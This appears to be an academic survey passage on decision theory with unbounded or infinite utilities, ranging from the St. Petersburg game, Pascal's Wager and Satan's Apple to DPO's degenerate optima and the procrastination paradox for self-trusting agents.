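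The expected payment is still infinite if we add 1,000 to every payment, halve every payment, or let the player play only when a die lands on six. The player who receives the extra 1,000 is better off however the coin lands, but an agent that compares only expected values is indifferent between all these games.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, uses this fact against Blaise Pascal's argument for belief in God. Pascal compares wagering for God, which means living in a way that fosters belief, with wagering against God. If God exists, wagering for God brings infinite utility, and all other outcomes have finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists. For any p above zero, wagering for God has the expected utility

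p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite number) = ∞,

while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. Pascal concludes that a rational person must wager for God.

Hájek accepts Pascal's premises but denies that the conclusion follows. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected utility is the same as if you wagered for God outright, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true if you wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Hájek extends this to everything a person might do, since even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer should assign some positive probability to ending up wagering for God. Every action therefore has infinite expected utility, and maximizing expected utility rules out nothing. Pascal's argument works for any positive p because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still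 infinite, but this also means that any positive probability of ending up wagering for God is enough to give an action infinite expected utility.

One repair, which Schlesinger proposed in 1994, is to break such ties by choosing the option that makes the infinite prize most likely. Hájek finds this plausible but points out that it adds a principle Pascal did not use. Another repair replaces ∞ with an infinite number from a richer number system, such as John Conway's surreal numbers. In that system, half of an infinite number ω is smaller than ω, so the coin toss has a lower expected utility than wagering outright. But ω + 1 is larger than ω, and Hájek reads Pascal as holding that nothing could be better than salvation. Bartha (2007), in *Taking stock of infinite value*, argues that relative utilities avoid this objection.

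An agent with unbounded utility may be unable to compute any expected utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that interacts repeatedly with an unknown environment and whose hypotheses include all computable functions. If its utility function is unbounded, then under some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may be implausible, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use expected utility to rank policies or even to call them tied.

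When utility is unbounded, expected utility can fail to converge. This happens, for example, with priors that give a hypothesis exponentially less weight the longer the program that describes it. The largest number that a program of a given length can compute grows faster with length than any computable function, so some short programs describe outcomes so good or so bad that their utility outweighs their low probability. The terms of the expected utility then do not shrink to zero, and their sum does not converge. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that with such priors, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

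### Favorable bets that guarantee a loss

Unbounded payoffs can cause trouble even when every option has a small, finite expected value. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes McGee's puzzle "Trouble in St. Petersburg". Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an endless list of bets on when that happens. Each bet has two conditions and is void if neither occurs.

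| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

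From bet 2 onwards, Bill is twice as likely to lose as to win, but the gain is one dollar more than twice the loss. Every bet therefore has a positive expected value. Yet if Bill takes them all, he loses exactly $1 however the coin lands, because he loses one dollar more on the bet after the one he wins. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, he gains $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

The expected values in the last column add up to $2, but the expected value of the whole package is −$1. This is the same kind of failure as in the example with actions 1/n. If Bill takes only the first N bets, his expected gain is 2 − 1/2ᴺ dollars. With N = 10, he loses $1 with probability 511/512 and gains $3,069 with probability 1/1,024. As N grows, this gain becomes larger and less likely, and it always contributes nearly $3 to the expected value, but it disappears when Bill takes every bet.

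No set of bets is best. Every finite set is worth less than $2, and adding another bet always improves it. If Bill leaves out only finitely many bets, his expected value is −$1 or lower. Any other set has no expected value, because its possible gains and its possible losses both have infinite sums. Taking only the odd-numbered bets, for example, gives

$1.50 − $2.50 + $2.625 − $2.875 + …,

where the terms approach $3 in size and keep changing sign.

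Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Bill must compare complete sets of bets. Each bet is favorable on its own, but it does not follow that he should accept all of them. They say the same about Satan's Apple, a puzzle in which Eve may take any finite number of slices of an apple but is punished for taking infinitely many.

### Should utility be bounded?

If every outcome has a utility between −M and M for some finite M, then so does every expected utility. The St. Petersburg game then has a finite value, Hájek's ties between options with infinite expected utility cannot occur, and Ivan cannot keep doubling the stakes. Those who favor bounded utility also argue that unbounded utility violates basic principles of rational choice.

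Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, use the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into finitely or countably many cases. Under this principle, if one option is better than another in every case, it is better overall. Now take two tickets, each paying the result of a separate St. Petersburg game, and an agent who prefers either ticket to any fixed payment. Whatever the first ticket turns out to pay, the agent would rather have the second, so by the principle the second is better. By the same reasoning the first is better than the second, which is a contradiction.

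Giving up the principle causes practical problems. Before either game has a result, the agent considers the two tickets equally good. But it knows that after learning the first result, whatever it is, it will be willing to pay, say, $100 to swap tickets. It would therefore pay something now to avoid learning the result. Russell and Isaacs show that people with these preferences also reject expert advice and choose strategies that are certain to do worse than others. An agent that maximizes the expected value of a bounded utility function avoids these problems because its overall expected utility is a weighted average of its expected utilities in the separate cases.

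The expected gain from a swap need not be infinite. In another puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, two lottery tickets A and B always pay neighboring powers of 2. For n = 0, 1, 2, …, the chance that A pays 2ⁿ dollars and B pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ is (1/8)(3/4)ⁿ, and the reverse is equally likely. If A pays v dollars, and v is more than 1, then B pays 2v with probability 3/7 and v/2 with probability 4/7, so B pays 8v/7 on average. If A pays $1, then B pays $2. Whatever A pays, it therefore seems worth a cent to swap it for B. But the tickets are interchangeable, so whatever B pays, it seems worth another cent to swap back. After two swaps, the owner has the original ticket and two cents less.

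Paul Christiano also argues against unbounded utilities in the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. One reply is that the trouble comes from gambles whose expected utility does not converge, and that unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. This condition excludes the St. Petersburg game and the two lottery tickets, but not Ivan's bets, each of which has only three possible results. An agent who accepts this reply therefore still needs a way to limit infinite combinations of acceptable gambles.

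Arntzenius and colleagues oppose bounding utility because a bound would rule out preferences that seem coherent. Suppose Methuselah prefers any chance of a longer life, however small, to a dollar, provided the extension is long enough. For every probability p above zero, there is then a number of years n such that p × U(n years) is greater than U($1), so U(n years) is greater than U($1)/p. Because U($1)/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, Methuselah's utility must be unbounded, yet it is hard to find anything irrational in his preferences.

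They also deny that unbounded utility causes Bill's trouble. If Ivan splits each bet into many small ones and offers each to a different person, every person gets a favorable bet, even if their utilities are bounded, and Ivan still makes $1 for certain. The second bet, for example, becomes four bets, each with a loss of $1 or a gain of $2.25. In their view, the puzzle arises because the sum of infinitely many expectations need not equal the expectation of the sum.

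This reply is less convincing for the lottery tickets, where two swaps are enough to lose money. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a version in which the player sees the value of one ticket, decides whether to swap, forgets that value, and then sees the value of the other. They hold that a player who cannot commit to a plan in advance will pay twice without being irrational. Russell and Isaacs treat such losses as evidence against the preferences. The disagreement is partly about whether a predictable loss shows a flaw in an agent's preferences or only that the agent cannot commit to a plan.

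Other positions fall between these two. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference imply that utility is bounded, and the post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes modified axioms that also allow unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs do not object to infinite utilities as such. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences by ordered lists of bounded numbers. The list with the higher first number is preferred, and later numbers matter only if the earlier ones tie. Pascal's problem could take this form, with the probability of salvation as the first number and all finite goods as the second. The coin toss would then be worse than wagering outright, as Schlesinger's rule also implies.

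Someone who adopts a bound must still choose which bounded function to use. Suppose an agent originally has utility u for u years of life and replaces it with u/(1 + u), which never exceeds 1. The agent still ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order, but the St. Petersburg gamble is now as good as about 3.2 years for certain. If the agent uses u/(1,000 + u) instead, the gamble is as good as about 9.6 years for certain. Both functions are bounded and increase with years of life, but the choice between them can determine what the agent does, as can the choice of discount factor in the waiting problem.

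Bounding utility also does not guarantee that a best option exists. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets you live for any finite time you choose. If your utility increases with the length of your life, no choice is best, whether or not your utility is bounded. With bounded utility, you can get as close to the supremum as you like by choosing a long enough life. If each year adds the same utility, there is no finite supremum, and you could always have gained arbitrarily more by choosing a longer life.

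### Sets of policies that omit their limits

Even if rewards are bounded and value is continuous, the best policy may not be in the set the agent must choose from. This can happen when a constraint requires some quantity to be positive, because positive numbers can converge to 0, which violates the constraint.

Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, study agents that maximize long-run average reward while spending prescribed shares of their time in certain states. For example, a maintenance plan might have to limit the share of time a component is broken. They calculate policies with linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. The variables are the long-run frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. The policy derived from these frequencies does not always reproduce them,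 so it can violate the prescribed shares. One way to prevent this is to require the agent to take every action with positive probability in the parts of the process that it can never leave.

In one of their examples, this requirement leaves the agent with no optimal policy. The agent moves between two states, A and B, and in each state it can stay or cross to the other. Staying in A gives a reward of 0.5, and everything else gives 0.1. Without the requirement, the agent should stay in A forever and get an average of 0.5, but the requirement forces it to leave A sometimes. It can do so arbitrarily rarely, so the supremum is still 0.5, but no permitted policy reaches it.

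Atia and colleagues restore an optimum by replacing "greater than 0" with "at least ε". One version applies this lower bound to the probability of each action. The best policy then leaves A with probability ε and returns from B with probability 1 − ε, and its average reward is

0.1 + 0.4(1 − ε)².

This is 0.424 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.492 for ε = 0.01. The other version applies the bound to the long-run frequency of each action in each state. Staying in A can then take up at most 1 − 3ε of the time, so the average reward is 0.5 − 1.2ε, which is 0.38 for ε = 0.1 and 0.488 for ε = 0.01.

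As ε shrinks, the two versions approach the same average reward but not the same behavior. With a bound on probabilities, an agent in B becomes almost certain to return to A at once. With a bound on frequencies, it must stay in B as often as it leaves, so it returns with probability 1/2 however small ε is. This difference has a shrinking effect on the average reward because the agent visits B less often. But if something else moved the agent to B, the choice of constraint would affect what it did there.

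In a larger example, Atia and colleagues found that the average reward rose towards about 0.36 as they reduced ε, but changed little once ε was below 0.0001, the value they used in their experiments. They also note that the solver's limited numerical precision imposes a lower bound on ε even if the programmer does not. A program can therefore return an "optimal" policy for a problem that has none, and that policy depends partly on the solver's settings.

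### Softmax policies and preference data

Many learning systems use a set of policies with the same gap. A softmax policy gives each action a a score θ(a) and takes that action with probability

exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The exponential of a real number is always positive, so a softmax policy never gives any action a probability of 0 or, if there are at least two actions, a probability of 1. If exactly one action is best, the policy that always takes it is missing from the set.

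Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and let d be the first action's score minus the second's. The value of the policy is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is about 0.993 for d = 5 and 0.99995 for d = 10. It approaches 1 as d grows, but no finite d reaches it. Training by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the scores in the direction that increases value fastest, slows as d grows because the slope shrinks towards zero. The difference d grows roughly as the logarithm of the training time, so the final policy depends on when training stops. Adding a bonus for random choice to the objective would restore a maximizer at a finite d, which would depend on the size of the bonus.

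Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a similar problem. It trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Let w be the preferred response and l the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the model from which training starts. For each pair, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

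β is supposed to control how far the model moves from its starting point. If 80% of people prefer w and 20% prefer l, the average loss is lowest when the ratio π(w)/π(l) is 4^(1/β) times its starting value, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. But if everyone prefers w, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, approaching 0 without reaching it. No set of scores in a softmax model then minimizes the loss, whatever the value of β.

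*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) pointed out this failure. When preferences are deterministic, the probability of the rejected response goes to zero whatever the value of β. The paper proposed a different loss with a finite target for the ratio. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) added that the problem is common in practice because most datasets contain only one or a few judgments of each pair, so preferences can look unanimous even if people would often disagree.

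DPO also doesn't determine how much probability all the other responses get, because the loss for a pair depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of its two responses. Suppose there are three possible responses. One model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.989, the rejected one 0.001 and the third 0.01. Another gives them 0.00989, 0.00001 and 0.9901. The ratio is 989 in both cases, so the loss is the same, even though the second model almost always produces the third response, which was never compared with anything.

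Razin and colleagues documented such shifts in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025). Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

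## Can choices that are each optimal add up to a bad policy?

An agent can get no reward even when optimal policies exist and each action it takes is the first step of one. Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent presses it and nothing after that, with no discounting and no deadline. The agent gets the same total reward whether it presses at step 1 or step 1,000, so waiting is always the first step of some optimal policy. But if the agent waits at every step, it never presses the button and its total reward is 0.

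This problem has infinitely many optimal policies, one for each step at which the agent could press the button, whereas the waiting problem had none because the payment kept growing. But an agent that chooses step by step can miss them all. Until the button is pressed, the best achievable value is V = 1. Pressing gives a reward of 1 and leaves nothing more to collect, while waiting gives 0 and leaves a value of 1. Both total 1, so both actions are greedy in the Bellman equation, and they tie again at the next step. An agent that always breaks the tie in favor of waiting never presses the button and gets a total reward of 0.

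The Bellman equation for the unpressed button is v = max(1, v), and every number from 1 upwards solves it. Value iteration starting from 0 reaches the correct value, 1, after one round. If it starts from 5, it stays at 5, and pressing then looks worse than waiting.

Randomizing helps only if the agent's chances of pressing are large enough. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step and presses on heads will eventually press with probability 1. An agent that presses with probability 1/4 at step 1, 1/8 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on has only about a 42% chance of ever pressing. Its policy is worth about 0.42, even though it also takes only conserving actions.

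### Thrifty and equalizing policies

In their book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage identified the missing condition. They called a policy *thrifty* if it takes only conserving actions, and *equalizing* if the value still to be collected tends to zero. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing.

*Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) proves this for processes whose rewards are never negative. The proof keeps track of what the agent has collected so far plus the best it could still achieve. After n steps this is

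Mₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ).

At the start it is V(s₀). By the Bellman equation, an action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at most V(s) on average, with equality exactly when the action is conserving. The expected value of Mₙ therefore stays the same as long as the agent takes conserving actions, drops when it does not, and never rises. Call its limit Λ. The collected part converges to the policy's own value, so

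Λ = V_π(s₀) + lim γⁿE[V(sₙ)].

Hence V(s₀) ≥ Λ ≥ V_π(s₀), and if V(s₀) is finite, the policy's shortfall splits into two parts:

V(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = [V(s₀) − Λ] + [Λ − V_π(s₀)].

The first bracket is the loss from actions that are not conserving. The second is value that the agent could always still collect but never does. Neither can be negative, so the policy is optimal if and only if both are zero.

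For example, suppose the agent first enters one of two rooms and cannot go back. The button in room A gives a reward of 1, and the button in room B gives a reward of 0.7.

| Policy | Λ | Value | Thrifty? | Equalizing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A and press | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Enter A and never press | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Enter B and press | 0.7 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Enter B and never press | 0.7 | 0 | no | no |

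The last policy loses 0.3 by entering the wrong room and 0.7 by never pressing.

In discounted processes with bounded rewards, γⁿE[V(sₙ)] tends to zero, so every policy is equalizing. This is why greedy actions were enough in those processes. With γ = 0.9, "never press" is equalizing but not thrifty, because waiting one step reduces the value of the payment from 1 to 0.9. The agent can see this mistake by looking one step ahead. With γ = 0.999, waiting one step loses only 0.001, so an agent whose estimates are off by more than that may still wait.

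Discounting does not have this effect if rewards grow fast enough to cancel the discounting, as they do in Hordijk and Tijms's process. Moving on is the only conserving action there, so the only thrifty policy is to move on forever. That policy is not equalizing, because the discounted value of what remains never shrinks. Therefore no policy is optimal.

Dubins and Savage worked with finitely additive probabilities. In *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, Sudderth (1972) restated their result for ordinary probabilities. He added measurability assumptions, which let him cover more payoff functions, and also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be ε-optimal.

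*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies the same characterization to an agent that tries to reach a target before it dies out. The best achievable value is 1 at the target and 0 after extinction, and the agent needs to conserve it only until it reaches one or the other. If every policy is certain to lead to one of these outcomes, every policy is equalizing. But if the agent can stay alive indefinitely without reaching the target, it can conserve the value forever and never succeed.

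### Fred's indifference

In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of an infinite series of occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He is certain that what he says now will not influence what he says later. Whatever he says later, his payoff is the same whether he says "0" or "1" now. He is therefore indifferent on each occasion, and he says "0" every time and wins nothing.

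Every policy is thrifty here, because Fred can still win the prize after any finite record of answers. A policy is equalizing if Λ equals the policy's own value. This general form of the condition works even though Fred never collects anything at a particular step and the value still to be collected does not shrink when he is going to win. Λ is the full value of the prize for both "always say 1" and "always say 0", but only "always say 1" wins the prize, so only that policy is equalizing.

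In the button problem, an agent that foresees it will never press the button has a reason to press it now. Fred has no such reason to choose one answer over another, even if he foresees all his answers, so whether he wins depends entirely on how he breaks ties. If he says "1" with probability 1/t on occasion t, independently each time, he wins with probability 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. If he uses 1/t² instead, the sum is finite and he loses with probability 1.

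Arntzenius and colleagues think the story leaves out the important possibility that Fred can form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, which would make him more likely to win. If he can do this and doesn't, he is irrational. If he can't, or if he forms the intention and still says "0" every time through bad luck, none of his decisions is irrational. They reject the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when none of the individual choices is, because people face decisions one at a time, and a norm for whole sequences would not motivate anyone at any particular moment.

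Bacon's *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (2011) gives another reason to distinguish what rationality requires at each step from what it requires over a whole sequence. In his puzzles, an agent can respond rationally to any single problem but not to all of them, even though the choices are independent. One way to get this result is to ask questions at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … of an hour past noon, so that there is no first question. The right answer is "1" if all earlier answers were "0", and "0" otherwise. If the agent ever answers "1" correctly, all earlier answers were "0", but each of those should have been "1". If the agent never answers "1", every answer is wrong. No sequence of answers is right throughout, so rationality cannot require one. Fred's case is different because many winning sequences are open to him.

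### Satan's Apple

Some sequences of favorable choices go wrong simply because the agent considers each choice separately. In a puzzle called "Trumped", God offers Donald two days in Heaven, followed by Purgatory forever, if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and the offers continue in this way. Donald accepts every time and never leaves Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that he should have considered which later offers he would accept.

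Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve, who does consider her later choices, may take any of them, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives the pieces utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a utility of −10. Taking no pieces is worth 0, taking only the first N is worth 1 − 1/2ᴺ, and taking all of them is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

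Satan argues for each piece separately. If Eve takes only finitely many other pieces, taking piece 1 gives her more apple without any penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. Taking it is therefore better whatever else she does, and the same holds for every other piece. If Eve has taken every piece so far, she can still get a value as close to 1 as she likes. Taking the next piece keeps that limit at 1, while refusing piece n lowers it by 1/2ⁿ. Dubins and Savage call a policy thrifty if it never lowers this limit, and the only thrifty policy is to take the whole apple.

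In one version of the puzzle, Eve chooses a complete set of pieces all at once. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why Satan's argument fails here by comparing it with a valid argument about clothes. Suppose you have finitely many outfits, so one of them must be best, and your green pants go better with any choice of shoes, socks and so on than your other pants do. Any outfit without the green pants would improve if you switched to them, so the best outfit includes them. This proof relies on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces, because adding a piece improves any finite set and every infinite set gets her expelled. As with Ivan's bets, they conclude that she should compare complete sets and choose one with a good outcome, such as the first million pieces.

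In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one after another. In Meacham's telling, he offers the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. What Eve should do depends on how her present choice affects her later ones. If she can bind herself irrevocably to a plan, she faces the same choice as in the all-at-once version and can commit to taking the first million pieces. If she cannot, but taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

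This influence has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny chance of relapse can ruin Eve. If she refuses piece 1 but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. An imperfect commitment works only if the chance of relapse shrinks fast enough, for example by half with each piece.

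Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if Eve is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take each piece, which gets her expelled. A plan she can revise does not help, because when piece 1,000,001 comes up, taking it is still better than refusing it. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on Eve's behalf. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other advisor should recommend taking his own piece for the same reason.

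This answer relies on causal decision theory, in which an action's value depends on what it would cause. In evidential decision theory, the value depends on what one should expect on learning that one has chosen the action. If advisor 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusal is evidence that they refuse too, which is a reason to refuse under evidential decision theory.

### Is the inability to bind oneself to blame?

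As with the lottery tickets, Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself, not on irrationality. Meacham calls the general idea behind this defense the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. Doing well in that problem does not excuse a theory that leads to disaster in the original one, just as nobody ignores a theory's bad results for ordinary agents because omniscient agents would avoid them. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but other theories do avoid the bad results at issue. Under his *cohesive decision theory*, an agent ranks complete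 strategies by the credences and utilities she started with and then takes the action that the best strategy prescribes, so she does what she would have bound herself to do.

Satan's Apple is a difficult test for the rule because it has no best strategy. Meacham handles such cases by permitting any strategy within a small margin of the supremum. "Stop after 100 pieces" is then permitted, but so is "stop after 1,000 pieces", and so on. He notes that the rule therefore permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. If she chose again at each offer, she could always choose a permitted strategy that stops later, and so take every piece. Meacham mentions theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen that require Eve to stop at a certain piece if she planned to in advance. These theories avoid the problem because she has already chosen one of the acceptable strategies and must keep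 to it.

Arntzenius and colleagues use the Binding Principle to defend causal decision theory, but it also helps that theory's main rival, evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she expects you to leave a second box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, causal decision theory recommends taking both, and followers of the evidential theory usually end up richer. Arntzenius answered in 2008 with a case in which they end up poorer. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether you will win it.

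An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whether the announcement is "win" or "lose", because a winning bet on them pays more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet costs less. It therefore expects to lose $7 over the series, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Meacham points out that an evidential agent who could bind itself would commit to the Yankees before the announcement, so by the Binding Principle its loss does not count against evidential decision theory. But binding does not help a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born.

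This kind of trouble can also arise with finitely many choices, as an example Meacham takes from Reed Richter shows. A man in the desert is an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo, with five hours left until nightfall. Death is waiting for him in one of the cities and has almost certainly predicted which one he will go to. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns around, and the same happens on the way to Damascus. If he follows causal decision theory at each step, he spends four extra hours walking back and forth, tired and thirsty, although he could have predicted this at the start.

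Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, draw a different conclusion from Eve's case. They call it a discontinuity at infinity because a sequence of improving choices converges to a choice whose utility is far below the limit of their utilities. Suppose Eve holds the entire apple, worth −9. She would pay to exchange it for the first piece alone, worth 1/2, then pay again for the first two pieces, worth 3/4, and so on. These sets converge to the entire apple. If a trader charges her half her gain from each exchange, she ends up with the entire apple again and has paid 5 units of utility. A *money pump* of this kind is normally used to argue that a person's preferences are irrational, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues argue that if neither binding nor a better model of deliberation can solve the problem, money pump arguments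 are invalid.

In the model of deliberation they consider, Eve revises her predictions about herself. She becomes more likely to take the current piece if she expects to stop at some later one, because taking it then looks good, and less likely if she expects to take everything, because refusing then looks good. Her predictions stop changing only when every probability of taking the next piece, given that she has taken all the earlier ones, is 0 or 1. But a probability of 0 can persist even when taking the piece would be better, because the revision rule can raise only probabilities that are already positive. Deliberation can therefore lead Eve to stop at a particular piece without giving her any reason to stop there.

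In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory against Satan's Apple without relying on binding. Whatever sequence of choices Eve makes, some other sequence would have been better, so the fact that she could have done better is not evidence that she chose badly. He also considers a series of favorable bets that ends when the player, Jacob, refuses one. If Jacob never refuses, he loses his stake with probability 1. Under causal decision theory, he should refuse the current bet if he is certain he will accept all later ones; if he is not certain, he cannot foresee the loss.

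The reply about Eve treats very different losses alike. She falls short of the supremum by less than 0.001 if she stops after ten pieces, but by 10 if she takes the whole apple, which is worse than taking nothing. The reply also doesn't apply to the button example, where optimal policies exist and never pressing is worth 1 less than any of them.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent at the button can avoid the trap if it correctly predicts its own behavior. If it will never press later, waiting is worth 0 and it should press now. The value V in the Bellman equation doesn't help with this prediction, because V is the value of continuing optimally, whether or not the agent will do so.

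Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that predict their successors by proving theorems about them. Such an agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the default is to press the button, and waiting leaves the agent unchanged and in the same situation one step later. It can then reason as follows:

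1. Suppose I wait now.
2. At the next step, either I will press, or I will have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press.
3. Whatever I can prove is true.
4. A press will therefore happen in either case, so waiting now is as good as pressing now.

The agent waits, faces the same choice again, repeats the argument and never presses. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who keep planning to do a task later.

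The argument depends on step 3. If a theory proves that all its theorems are true, it also proves that 0 = 1 is not one of them, and so proves its own consistency. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can do this. So if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, an agent that reasons in it cannot use step 3, finds no justification for waiting, and presses at once. But for the same reason, it cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself if the justification relies on its successor's proofs. This is called the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to it must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

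Giving each successor its own theory means that no theory has to prove that its own theorems are true, but a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong limits this approach. Suppose each theory in a computable list T₁, T₂, T₃, … extends Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and proves that all theorems of the next theory are true. Then every theory on the list is unsound, meaning that it proves something false.

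For the proof, suppose agent n waits if Tₙ proves that some later agent will press the button, and presses it otherwise. Within Tₙ, agent n + 1 either presses or waits. If it waits, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 will press, and since Tₙ implies that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, such an agent does press. Tₙ therefore proves that some agent after n presses, so agent n waits. The same argument works for every n, so all the agents wait, and what their theories have proved is false.

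These theories can still be consistent, because although we can confirm by arithmetic that any particular agent waits, no finite number of such confirmations contradicts the claim that some later agent presses. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason tend to be consistent but put tasks off forever.

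A common objection is that the agents' reasoning has no base case. Each agent leaves the button to its successor, and nothing in the argument establishes that any of them will press it. If the chain of successors must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent has built in a countdown, then the last agent cannot rely on anyone else and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a partial solution that uses a countdown. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each further theory add the assumption that the theorems of the one below it are true. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to a successor with T₆, and so on down to T₀, so it can put off pressing the button at most seven times. But the agent also cannot use this argument to justify an eighth change to itself, so Fallenstein and Soares find the solution unsatisfying. The objection correctly identifies the mistake, but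 a designer who wants an agent to trust an unlimited line of successors cannot fix it with a countdown.

Unlimited trust is possible for some goals. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) constructs an infinite sequence of theories that are sound if ZFC is consistent. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A mechanical check settles whether any particular n encodes such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

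Consistency is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world". If the claim that the world is never destroyed were false, the world would be destroyed at some particular time, and arithmetic could verify this and contradict the claim. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic therefore cannot prove such a claim if it is false. The claim "someone will press the button eventually" is different because no particular time could show that it is false.

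With discounting, a finite check can refute a false claim that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button now. Fallenstein and Soares let the agent compare discounted sums of utilities, each between 0 and 1. After any number of steps, the rest of the sum is at most the total of the remaining weights, which tends to zero. If an action is worse than the default, a long enough finite calculation will therefore prove it. For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and pressing now brings a utility of 1. If nobody has pressed after 22 steps, waiting can bring at most about 0.985, the total of the remaining weights, so it was worse than pressing. An agent that compares discounted sums can trust an unlimited line of successors about such claims.

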